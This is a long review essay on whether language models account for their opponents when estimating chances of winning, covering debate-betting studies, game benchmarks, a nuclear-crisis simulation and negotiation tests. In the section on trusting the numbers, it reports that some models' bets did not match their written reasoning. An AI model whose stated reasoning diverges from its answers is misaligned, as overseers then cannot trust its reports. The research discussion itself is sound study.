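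The competitors should read both speeches before they answer, since otherwise it is rational to put some extra weight on their own. Repeating the debates with the opponent's speech hidden would show how much of the difference between the weights on the two speeches comes from missing information. Telling the competitor only how hard the motion is for most debaters would test the quiz model directly. A rational competitor should move its estimated chance of winning towards 50% when it learns that its speech was good because the motion was easy.

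The researchers should then fit the same equation to the actual results and compare each competitor's weights with the fitted ones, which may not be 1 and 1. Inconsistent judges make strength matter less, and judges who prefer the last speaker give that side a real advantage, which a competitor is right to count on. Suppose the results give a weight of 0.8 for each side's strength. A competitor whose estimates imply 0.9 for its own strength and 0.3 for its opponent's neglects its opponent. One with weights of 0.8 and 0.8 but a much higher b than the results give is generally optimistic, and one with 1.6 and 1.6 exaggerates in both directions.

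Researchers also need to ask about each side's chances, preferably in separate conversations so that one answer does not determine the other. The table shows the estimates each error would produce at full strength if the sides are evenly matched and the competitor has read both speeches.

| Competitor | Easy task: own chance | Easy task: opponent's chance | Hard task: own chance | Hard task: opponent's chance |
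|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| General optimism about itself | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Habit of stating high numbers | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Egocentrism | 73% | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| Focalism | 73% | 73% | 27% | 27% |

All four errors give 73% in the first column. That is the only column researchers can fill in if they ask competitors only about their own chances in contests where both sides do well.

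The competitor should also rate the strength of both speeches. If its rating of the opponent's speech does not rise when the evidence file improves, it has failed to assess the opponent. If the rating rises but the win estimate stays the same, it has assessed the opponent but ignored that assessment when estimating its chances. These failures may need different remedies. A copy of the model that is not competing could also read both speeches and predict the winner. If it weighs the two sides equally while the competing copies do not, the error comes from having a side in the debate. If it makes the same error about whichever debater the question names, the cause is more likely to be focalism.

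## Do language models in debates take the other side into account?

Language models that debate each other take some account of whom they are facing, but not enough to bring their win estimates down to a realistic level. Prasad and Nguyen found this in 240 debates, which are the most direct evidence on the question. They also found that the estimates rise as a debate goes on, even though the models have read most of the opponent's case by then. Their experiment doesn't fully test opponent neglect, because they never made a motion easier or harder for both sides or changed one side's strength while keeping the other's the same.

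### How the debates worked

Prasad and Nguyen posted their study in May 2025 and revised it in June. Newer models have since overtaken all ten that they tested. The models debated policy questions, such as whether voters should be able to recall US state governors and whether governments should leave most space operations to private companies.

Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. In each round, the two debaters wrote their speeches at the same time, and then each bet between 0 and 100 that it would win. The table shows what a debater had read when it placed each bet.

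| Bet | Own speeches | Opponent's speeches |
|---|---|---|
| After the opening | Opening | None |
| After the rebuttal | Opening, rebuttal | Opening |
| After the closing | Opening, rebuttal, closing | Opening, rebuttal |

A debater therefore always had access to one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This can justify giving more weight to its own performance, and so a high estimate in a particular debate, but not a high average over both sides. A debater also couldn't easily ignore the opposing case, because the rebuttal instructions required it to quote the claims it was attacking.

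Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four configurations. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated an identical copy of itself and was told so. One of these self-debate configurations also stated in the prompt that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, and another let the copies see each other's bets. Each model debated other models about 12 times, and debated its copy once on every motion in each self-debate configuration.

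| Configuration | Average opening estimate | Average closing estimate | Rise | Debates in which both sides closed above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.3 points | 61.7% |
| Self-debate | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 points | 35.0% |
| Self-debate, told the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 points | 0% |
| Self-debate, public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 10.7 points | 33.3% |

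### Both sides expect to win

By the sum rule, all eight averages should have been 50%. After the closing speeches in debates between different models, the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning added up to about 167% on average, instead of 100%.

The last column gives a second check, since two calibrated debaters can both put their chances above 75% in at most a third of their debates. When different models debated, both sides did so in 37 of the 60 debates. Even if exactly one side had been above 75% and had won in each of the other 23, only 60 of the 97 estimates above 75%, or 62%, would have come from the winning side.

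The shares for ordinary self-debates and for public bets are close to the limit of a third, but this is not evidence of good calibration. A calibrated pair could reach the limit only if, in every remaining debate, exactly one copy was more than 75% confident and that copy won. The averages of about 75% also rule out good calibration.

These figures show that the models were overconfident about winning but, as with the college debaters, they don't show why. The differences between the configurations are more informative, because the configurations gave the debaters different information about their opponents.

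### Facing a copy

Models' opening estimates of their chances of winning were about 9 points lower against a copy of themselves than against a different model. The opponent's equal ability therefore had some effect on the estimates, but it should have lowered the average by 23 points. The effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Different model: opening | Different model: closing | Copy: opening | Copy, told 50%: opening | Copy, told 50%: closing |
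|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72% | 83% | 71% | 55% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 83% | 56% | 50% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 80% | 55% | 49% | 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (14B) | 79% | 86% | 77% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 64% | 43% | 36% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 68% | 88% | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 82% | 67% | 57% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
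| Qwen-Max | 73% | 89% | 62% | 43% | 62% |
| QwQ (32B) | 79% | 93% | 71% | 50% | 50% |

DeepSeek Chat's opening estimate was 20 points lower against a copy of itself, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 22 points lower, which put it below 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 hardly changed theirs. So at least some of the models could draw roughly the right conclusion from being told they faced an equal, while others were told the same thing and didn't use it.

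All ten models opened above 60% against other models, so it is unlikely that a few outliers caused the high average. The exact figures for each model are less certain because each is based on about a dozen bets. Gemini 2.0 Flash's openings against its copy varied especially widely, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The opening level also depends on the set-up. In a further test with four rounds, five models opened at 49.7% on average.

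### When the prompt gives the odds

When models debating themselves were told that their chance of winning was 50%, their opening estimates averaged 50.0%, 14 points lower than those of models that had to work it out. They could have simply repeated the number, so we can't conclude much from this about whether they compared themselves with the opponent. The result does show that adding a single line can change the estimates a lot.

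The average is also closer to 50% than most of the individual answers, because low opening estimates from Gemini 2.0 Flash (36%) and Qwen-Max (43%) cancelled out high ones from models such as GPT-4o mini. Only o3-mini opened at 50% in every debate.

By the closing round, the average had risen to 57.1%. Prasad and Nguyen treat this as further evidence that confidence escalates, but about half of the rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which had started too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash ended closer to 50% than it began. Without these two models, the average rose from about 53% to 57%, which is a much smaller change but still in the wrong direction. o3-mini and QwQ, which both reason at length before answering, gave estimates that were no higher at the end than at the start. In debates against other models, where they had no such number to go by, their closing estimates were 85% and 93%.

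### When the prompt says that the opponent is highly skilled

Prasad and Nguyen came closest to testing opponent neglect directly in a variant reported in an appendix, where they told the models that the opponent was highly skilled. The average opening estimate was 63.9%, compared with 64.1% in ordinary self-debates.

In the two-weight model, an estimate of 64.1% corresponds to log-odds of 0.58. Suppose that "highly skilled" means an opponent 1 unit stronger than the debater would otherwise assume. A debater that gave this information full weight would lower its log-odds to 0.58 − 1 = −0.42, or about 40%. With half weight, it would lower them to 0.08, or 52%. An estimate of 63.9% implies a weight of about 0.01.

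General optimism alone would not produce this result. An optimistic model that weighed both sides equally would start with too high an estimate, but would still lower it on learning that the opponent was stronger. The models also probably didn't overlook the added line, since they responded strongly to the one about 50%. They seem to have adopted the odds they were given, but failed to work out how the opponent's skill affected their own chances.

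Another possible explanation is that the models already assumed they would face a strong debater, so the line gave them no new information. Or they may have known that the opponent was a copy. A debater that learns its copy is highly skilled can conclude that it is highly skilled too, so its odds stay the same. An optimist with equal weights would then say 64% both with and without the line. Prasad and Nguyen don't give the wording of this prompt, so we can't rule this out. They don't give the number of debates either.

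The warning about the opponent's skill may have had more effect later in the debate. Estimates rose by only 6.7 points between the opening and the closing, compared with 11.1 points in ordinary self-debates. Perhaps the models did not use the warning until they could read the opponent's speeches, which they then took more seriously. But the difference is only 4.4 points, and without the sample size there is no way to tell how much of it is chance.

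A cleaner version of this test would accurately describe some opponents as weak and others as strong, without mentioning the debater's own ability. If estimates were as high against the strong opponents as against the weak ones, the result would be much harder to explain without opponent neglect.

### Why the rise matters

Debaters learn more about the opponent as the debate goes on, so they should get better at telling which debates they are winning. Their estimates of their chances should rise in some debates and fall in others. If both sides are calibrated, the average estimate has to stay at 50% in every round.

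A debater that starts out too confident should usually become less confident as the debate goes on. If it first puts its chance of winning at 73% but wins only half of its debates, it will find the opposing speeches better than it expected more often than worse. In debates between different models, average confidence instead rose from 72.9% after the opening to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing. Confidence rose for nine of the ten models, including by 21 points for Gemma 3, and fell by about 1 point for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

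Opponent neglect can explain why confidence rises from 72.9% at the first bet to 83.3% at the last. A fixed amount of general optimism can't, because in the two-weight model it adds the same amount to the log-odds in every round. Suppose each new speech adds 0.6 to the strength of the side that gives it, and a debater counts its own speeches fully but its opponent's at half weight. Each side gives two more speeches between the first bet and the last, so the debater's log-odds rise by 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The actual rise in log-odds is also about 0.6, but I chose the speech values to make the example fit, so the match is not evidence for these particular weights.

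The rise could also be unrelated to the opponent. After a model has defended a position three times, its stated confidence may increase simply because its own confident speeches fill the conversation. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, looked for such an effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 15 questions and then responded to four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. Confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points for Claude, while the increases of 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini weren't statistically significant.

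This counts slightly against the idea that long conversations inflate confidence by themselves. But on factual and technical questions, the models started at 98% to 100% and had almost no room to rise. Harshavardhan describes collecting confidence through a follow-up that appeared only once per conversation, so it is unclear how the study compared the first and last turns. The models were also newer than Prasad and Nguyen's and had no side to defend. A better control would have a debater write all three speeches without seeing an opponent's, and check whether its win estimate rises by as much.

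### Seeing the opponent's bet

Public bets gave each copy another reason to reconsider. If a debater bets 64 and then sees that its identical opponent also bet about 64, it learns that an equally capable judge of the same debate expects the opposite result. Two rational debaters who trusted each other's bets would move towards estimates that add up to 100%. Instead, the copies' average bet rose by 10.7 points, almost exactly as much as when the bets were private.

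This fits opponent neglect well, since the debaters could see the other side's bets and this made no visible difference to their average bet. They had some reason to discount what they saw, because a debater may bluff when its opponent is watching. But there is little sign that the models bluffed, since their opening bets averaged 63.5% in public and 64.1% in private.

The paper is inconsistent about whether these debaters were told their odds. Its main text describes public bets without any statement of the odds, but the prompt in its appendix includes the line about 50%. The results suggest that the main text is right, since models that certainly received that line opened at 50.0%. If the public bettors received it too, it had almost no effect on their bets.

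### How far to trust the numbers

The bets are an imperfect measure of what the models expected, because the betting rule did not reward honesty and up to 16.5% of bets did not match the model's private reasoning. Prasad and Nguyen took these mismatches as a warning that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

Mismatches between the models' bets and their written reasoning are too few to account for the overconfidence. If 16.5% of bets had been 50 points too high, they would have raised the average by only about 8 points, whereas closing bets in debates between different models averaged 33 points above 50%. But a match doesn't prove that a bet is sincere, because a model that has decided on a high bet can write reasons to support it.

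A panel of AI judges decided the debates between different models, and its members often disagreed. The two sides' chances of winning must still add up to 100%, because each debate has only one winner, but the disagreement makes it hard to tell how well calibrated any single model was. With about 12 debates per model, one changed verdict moves a win rate by about 8 percentage points.

The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, which may mean that the motions were easier to attack than to defend, or that the judges favoured the opposition. Calibrated estimates would therefore have averaged about 70% for the opposition and 30% for the other side, so the overall closing average of 83% was too high even for the favoured side. If the same imbalance applied in the self-debates, the statement that each copy had exactly a 50% chance was wrong for nearly every debater who read it, although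 it was right on average. A copy that opposed the motion and estimated its chance at 65% may have been close to correct.

Some of the debates between different models must have been mismatches, since the ten models ranged from small open-weight ones to much larger commercial ones. Prasad and Nguyen report estimates by model and round, but not by the strength of the opponent. Anyone with the transcripts could check whether a debater's estimate fell after it read a better rebuttal. This would help to separate neglect of the opponent from optimism without running new debates.

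### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication with models released in 2026. The findings may not apply to newer models, because the ten models tested differed greatly from one another and newer ones are much more advanced. More recent studies examine how models respond to rival answers, but they measure confidence in an answer or preference between answers, rather than a debater's estimate of its chance of winning.

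In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect until they agreed. Unlike Prasad and Nguyen's debaters, they could change sides, and they often did so for good reason. In 577 cases, the first speaker was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer and its partner corrected it, so models can take an opposing argument into account when they are allowed to concede. When a model defended its original answer instead, its confidence did not fall. That may be reasonable if the model had a good reply to the objection, but *CRAwDAD* links the pattern to the systematic overconfidence that earlier studies found in language models.

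*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that models' stated confidence tracks other models' arguments at all. It studied cooperative debate, in which models exchange answers to reach a better joint one rather than to win. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Ministral stated 98.1% confidence on average after debating and was right 14.4% of the time. On difficult knowledge questions, Qwen was 4.2 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones when it revised its work alone, but only 1.4 points more confident when it debated. In more than half of the teams of Qwen or Ministral models, every member stated exactly the same confidence.

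If models state high numbers almost regardless of the evidence, an estimate that stays at 64% against a skilled opponent may show that the model is insensitive to evidence in general, rather than that it ignores the other side in particular. Prasad and Nguyen's models were not that rigid, since several changed their estimates by 10 to 20 points when they learned that they faced a copy of themselves. But it is still worth testing whether a debater responds to changes in its own strength as well as in its opponent's.

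A model can also overrate itself when it can see its rival's work. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had models compare their own answers with those of other models, on questions where the researchers knew which answer was better. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer better 73% of the time, but it was actually better 66% of the time. Weaker models made the opposite error and often preferred a rival's reasoning even when their own answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3's 7-point error is small compared with the overestimates in the debates. However, these models were choosing between finished answers and had not spent three rounds arguing that one of them was right.

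## Do language models take account of the opponent in games?

Games are convenient for studying opponent neglect because they have clear winners and researchers can repeat them thousands of times. But most game benchmarks record only who won, and not whether the players expected to win. A few studies have examined what language models believe about their opponents. Many models play differently against people than against other AIs, though their beliefs about a particular opponent can be badly wrong. None of these studies asked the models to estimate their chances of winning.

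### What game benchmarks record

Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, runs one of the largest game benchmarks. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. Every pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of poker. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were among the leading ones in February 2026, but newer models have since overtaken them. Success in one game did not guarantee success in another. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most.

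The benchmark does not collect players' estimates of their chances of winning, but it provides most of what a test of opponent neglect would need. Its chess ratings can serve as the measures of strength in the two-weight model because they come from the Bradley–Terry model, which relates strength to the true odds in the same way. Researchers would only have to tell each player who its opponent is and ask for its expected score, counting a draw as half a win. They would ask for expected scores rather than chances of winning because, when games can end in a draw, only the two players' expected scores must add up to 100%.

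The table shows what o3, the third-highest rated model, should answer against three opponents. The table assumes the usual Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and measures strength relative to the average rating of the eleven models.

| o3's opponent | Expected score from the ratings | With half weight on the opponent | With no weight on the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
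| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 54% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 78% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 89% |

The error would be largest against the strongest opponent, Gemini 3 Pro. If o3 gave that opponent half weight, it would predict taking slightly more than half the points, when Gemini 3 Pro should take 86% of them.

Researchers could also ask players for their chances of winning repeatedly during a game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to estimate each side's chances throughout the game. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the gap between them widened in the middle game. Researchers could compare these estimates with the players' own to see whether a losing player's stated chances kept rising, as they did for both sides in the debates between language models. In Werewolf, the right answer depends on the role. The villagers won 57%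 of 500 games in which Gemini 3 Pro controlled all eight players, so if all players are equally skilled, a villager should put its side's chances at about 57% and a werewolf at about 43%.

Results cannot replace these answers, because a player can win without adapting to its opponent. This is true even in poker, where the organisers wanted to see how well models adapt. They gave each player the full history of up to 100 hands and revealed both players' cards after every hand. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), eight older models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, played a simplified form of poker against CFR+, a program that computes a nearly unbeatable strategy and uses it against everyone. All eight lost.

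A model's bets also don't reliably show what it expects. In one hand, GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak and preferred to fold, although a calculator put its chance of winning at about 60%. In another, the small model Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold and then raised.

### Playing differently against people and AIs

Models do respond to a description of their opponents in a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, then 15 after another step of the same reasoning, and eventually 0. A player's guess therefore shows how far it expects the others to reason.

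Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One prompt described the opponents as humans, another as "other AI models" and a third as "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The table shows the median guesses of some of the models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
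|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim counts 21 of the 28 models as adjusting properly to their opponents. These models typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, guessed much lower against AIs than against humans but failed Kim's test because it guessed half a point higher against AIs like itself than against other AIs. Twenty-three of the 28 models would pass a test that required only a significantly lower guess against other AIs than against humans.

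Three of these models also took part in Prasad and Nguyen's debates. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same guess against every opponent, and its opening win estimate hardly changed when it debated a copy of itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted to their opponents in both experiments. Some models may respond more than others to facts about an opponent, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

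A model can take account of its opponents and still misjudge them. If the 28 models had played one another using the guesses they made against other AIs, the average guess would have been about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually guessed 5, would have beaten the twelve models that usually guessed 0. Those twelve overestimated how far their rivals would reason, at least in a field that included some old models.

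Kim concludes that models rank themselves above other AIs and other AIs above humans. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is thin, since guesses averaged only about 1 point lower against AIs "like you" than against other AIs. The ranking also doesn't imply that a model expects to beat its equals. A model that guesses 0 against AIs like itself expects them to reason as well as it does, so it has no reason to think it will win. Many of the debaters still expected to win when they faced a copy of themselves.

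The models may also have relied on descriptions of the game in their training data. Economists have studied this game for three decades, and textbooks explain that people tend to guess in the twenties or thirties and that perfectly rational players choose 0. A model could repeat these two facts without being able to assess an unfamiliar opponent. Kim used only one wording for each type of opponent, so we don't know how much the results depend on the phrasing.

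### Forecasting a rival's next move

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models the harder task of learning about a specific rival from its behaviour. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model rated its own ability to forecast the rival, predicted the rival's next action and then chose its own. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored these options from −95 to 1000, but the models could not see the scores.

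| Model | Average error in points | Average underestimate of the rival's escalation | Forecasts within 50 points | Underestimates of 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 expected too little escalation from its rivals, Gemini expected too much, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out, so the models had no shared tendency to underestimate their rivals. Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for the three models, but these figures average only the cases in which a model underestimated its rival, so any forecaster that sometimes guesses too low would show such a bias.

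The scores are a rough measure of accuracy. A forecast of diplomatic protests (3 points) is within 50 points of the right answer even if the rival sends troops across the border (50 points), while confusing the two gravest nuclear threats is a 100-point error. Accuracy also depends on how predictable the rival is. A useful comparison would be the accuracy of always predicting that the rival will repeat its last action.

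Payne compares the models' ratings of their own forecasting with their actual accuracy, but without quantifying the match. He considers GPT-5.2's self-assessment accurate. In one game it wrote that it could express uncertainty but had not turned this into better predictions, and it did keep underestimating its rivals in games without a deadline. However, its average error was much smaller than Gemini's. Establishing whether the self-ratings are informative would require checking whether a model's forecasts were better on turns when it rated itself highly, which is possible because Payne recorded the ratings on every turn and has published the results.

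Some of the worst forecasts came when a model had noticed the danger but did not act on it. Near the end of one game with a deadline, Claude was far ahead and wrote that it was "close to total victory". It read GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as weakening resolve, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched one. However, Payne chose these examples for their drama, and it is often reasonable to expect a rival with a long record of restraint to stay restrained.

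The procedure may also have made the models pay more attention to their rivals, because every turn included a direct question about what the rival would do. The students Windschitl and colleagues studied also paid more attention to their competitor when the question was about the competitor. Payne's forecasts show what models can do when asked about the rival, but a model asked only whether it will win may never consider the rival's next move.

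### Confident guesses about a hidden piece

A model can be very confident about an opponent's secret and almost always wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested this in a variant of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The king is royal at first, but from the fourth turn onwards each player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. Every turn, the model chose a move and estimated how likely each of the opponent's pieces was to be royal. The software logged each transfer, so Joshi could check these estimates afterwards.

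Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. If its estimates had been calibrated, about 31 or more of those pieces would have been royal, but only one was. The result was similar in both batches of games, with none of 22 pieces royal in the first and one of 40 in the second.

Other models did better, but on very small samples. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8, which could be consistent with reasonable calibration. When Joshi allowed Gemini 3 Flash to write longer answers, it was right in 4 of 10. A single researcher did the study, and it needs replication.

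All the games were against the same simple chess program, which transferred royal status at almost random times. No method that Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracker, reliably did better than giving every remaining piece the same probability. The model could therefore hardly have been expected to find the royal piece, but it made confident predictions when it should have spread its probabilities widely.

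Captures are also an unfavourable sample, because a piece that is easy to take is unlikely to be the one the opponent most needs to protect. The figure of 1 in 62 therefore makes the model's beliefs look worse than they were in general. When Joshi scored its beliefs on every turn after the first few, they were still worse than an even guess, but by much less. The model was still wrong to be confident when it made the captures, because it could see which pieces were exposed and should have lowered their probabilities.

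It is less clear that the problem involves opponents at all. Joshi notes that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of 15 models on ordinary questions in another benchmark, ConfidenceBench. He argues that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess error at captures came from the high-confidence cases. But he measured error with the Brier score, and a few confident mistakes would dominate that score for almost any overconfident model. A fairer test would be to ask the same model about something equally hidden that no opponent controls, such as the order of a shuffled deck.

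The model's stated beliefs also had little connection with its moves. In 91 captures where it had named at least two candidates for the royal piece, it took one of them only 24 times, about as often as expected by chance. In one game, it gave two squares a 70% and a 20% chance of holding the royal piece, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece turned out to be royal, so the model won, and a benchmark that records only results would count the game as a success.

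### Anticipating a crowd of rivals

In some games, the best strategy depends on what hundreds of others will do. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields. Here the budget was 100 campaign trips and the battlefields were nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match.

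No division beats all others. An almost equal split gives eight states 11 trips and one state 12. A player who expects this can beat it by putting only 4 trips in one state and 12 in each of the others. That plan loses to one that gives up two states, and so on. The most successful entries usually concentrated on about five states but made a few trips to the rest, enough to win any that an opponent had left empty.

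In the final tournament, 207 human entries and 207 from 26 language models all played one another. Human entries took the top ten places, as they had in an earlier tournament with fewer AI entries. The prompt told the models to expect several hundred human entries and about as many from AIs. Even so, 27% of the models' entries, compared with 7% of the human entries, gave more than 11 trips to only one state, as an almost equal split does. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that the models' strategies were "less well calibrated to the distribution of opponents' play".

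Scores differed widely between models, which the headline result does not show. The point totals imply that the average human entry scored about 238 out of a possible 413, and the average AI entry about 175. But Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, all well above the average human. Small and older models pulled the AI average down. Since the organisers collected the entries in late 2025, the result is weak evidence about today's leading models.

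Participants could submit a different entry to each of the three tournaments, one of which was for humans only, but they hardly changed their strategies when AIs joined. One division of trips finished in the top three every time. Dagaev and colleagues infer that people relied on the rules of the game more than on who they were playing. The result therefore doesn't show that people won by thinking harder about their opponents. Their rules of thumb happened to suit the competition better than the models' did.

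### From predicting moves to judging the odds

These studies all concern opponent models, meaning a language model's beliefs about the other side's strength, information, aims or next move. An agent doesn't need a good opponent model to judge its odds well, and it may neglect the opponent even if it has one. In rock-paper-scissors between equals, neither player can reliably predict the other's next move, but a player who expects to win half of the games that aren't drawn is calibrated. A chess player may foresee every reply from a stronger opponent and still overrate its chances because its own attack looks promising.

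How well a model predicts its opponents' moves therefore does not show whether it is prone to opponent neglect, so the poor predictions in the Blotto tournament are not evidence of it. The twelve models that guessed 0 against other AIs assumed that their rivals would reason as far as possible, but if asked about their chances, they might have claimed either no advantage or a 70% chance of winning.

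Researchers could test this in Payne's simulation by also asking the model for its chance of winning on each turn. Suppose a model's position is equally good on two sets of turns, but it forecasts that its opponent will make a major nuclear escalation on one set and show restraint on the other. If the model loses more often when it forecasts escalation, its stated chance of winning should be lower on those turns by about as much as its actual win rate is. If the forecasts are accurate but the win estimates barely change, the model is predicting its opponent's behavior without taking it into account in those estimates. Researchers should ask for the win estimate before the forecast on half of the turns, because asking about the opponent first may reduce the neglect they are trying to measure.

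## Do language models take account of the other side in negotiations and auctions?

Language models take account of the other side when they negotiate, but they often gain little from it and sometimes do worse because of it. In auctions for something worth the same to every bidder, they pay too much because they don't allow enough for what winning implies about their rivals' estimates. The evidence is mostly offers, bids and beliefs about the other side, so it bears on opponent neglect less directly than the debates, where models stated how likely they were to win.

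### What takes the place of the odds

Both sides can gain from a deal, so a negotiation usually has no winner. A negotiator instead has to judge the chance that the other side will accept an offer. That chance depends on the other side's reservation price, which is the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would take.

Suppose a seller with a reservation price of $60 can make one offer to a buyer, whose own reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $100. The seller's expected gain is

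chance that the buyer accepts × (price − 60)

The best price is $80, which half of such buyers would accept, so the seller can expect to gain $10. If the seller then learns that the buyer's range is really $60 to $140, it should ask for $100 and can expect to gain $20. A seller that thinks only about its own costs will still ask for $80 and can expect to gain only $15.

In an auction, a bidder's expected profit is

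chance of winning × (expected value of the item if the bid wins − price paid)

A bidder can therefore misjudge its chance of winning, or what the item will be worth if it wins.

The sum rule applies to how negotiators divide the gains from a deal, but not to their chance of reaching one, because both sides can be right to expect a deal. The two shares of any deal add up to 100%, so the shares that calibrated negotiators expect must also add up to 100% on average. Identical negotiators can still be right to expect unequal shares, because their roles differ. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When models faced copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Shares also depended on the opponent. Against other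 companies' models, Google's strongest model took 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's strongest took only 27% as a seller.

### What models believe about the counterpart

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, which records a model's estimates about the other side as they bargain. Thirteen models that newer ones have since overtaken, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each negotiated a single price with a program 1,800 times. The program's reservation price, urgency (from 0 to 1) and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden from the model. GPT-5.2 put the program's offers into words but couldn't change them.

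The models reported their beliefs about all three as they bargained. The error for the reservation price is the distance between the estimate and the truth, as a share of the allowed price range. The error for urgency is the distance on the scale from 0 to 1. For stance, the model gives each of the three possibilities a probability, and the error is half the sum of the squared differences from the truth. For example, a model that gives 60% to aggressive, 30% to neutral and 10% to conciliatory scores

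½ × (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.13

if the counterpart is aggressive. Giving each stance a third always scores 0.33. The combined belief error in the table is the average of the three errors, so lower is better. The available gain is the difference between the two reservation prices.

| Model | Deals reached when one was possible | Share of available gain | Combined belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 69% | 0.222 |
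| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 69% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 66% | 0.229 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 100% | 64% | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 64% | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 62% | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 61% | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 98% | 60% | 0.237 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99% | 60% | 0.212 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97% | 60% | 0.236 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 53% | 0.242 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 100% | 52% | 0.247 |
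| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 19% | 0.251 |

Across the 13 models, the accuracy of a model's beliefs correlated only weakly with how good its deals were. The rank correlation was about 0.36, which could easily be chance with so few models. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but got worse deals than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the least accurate.

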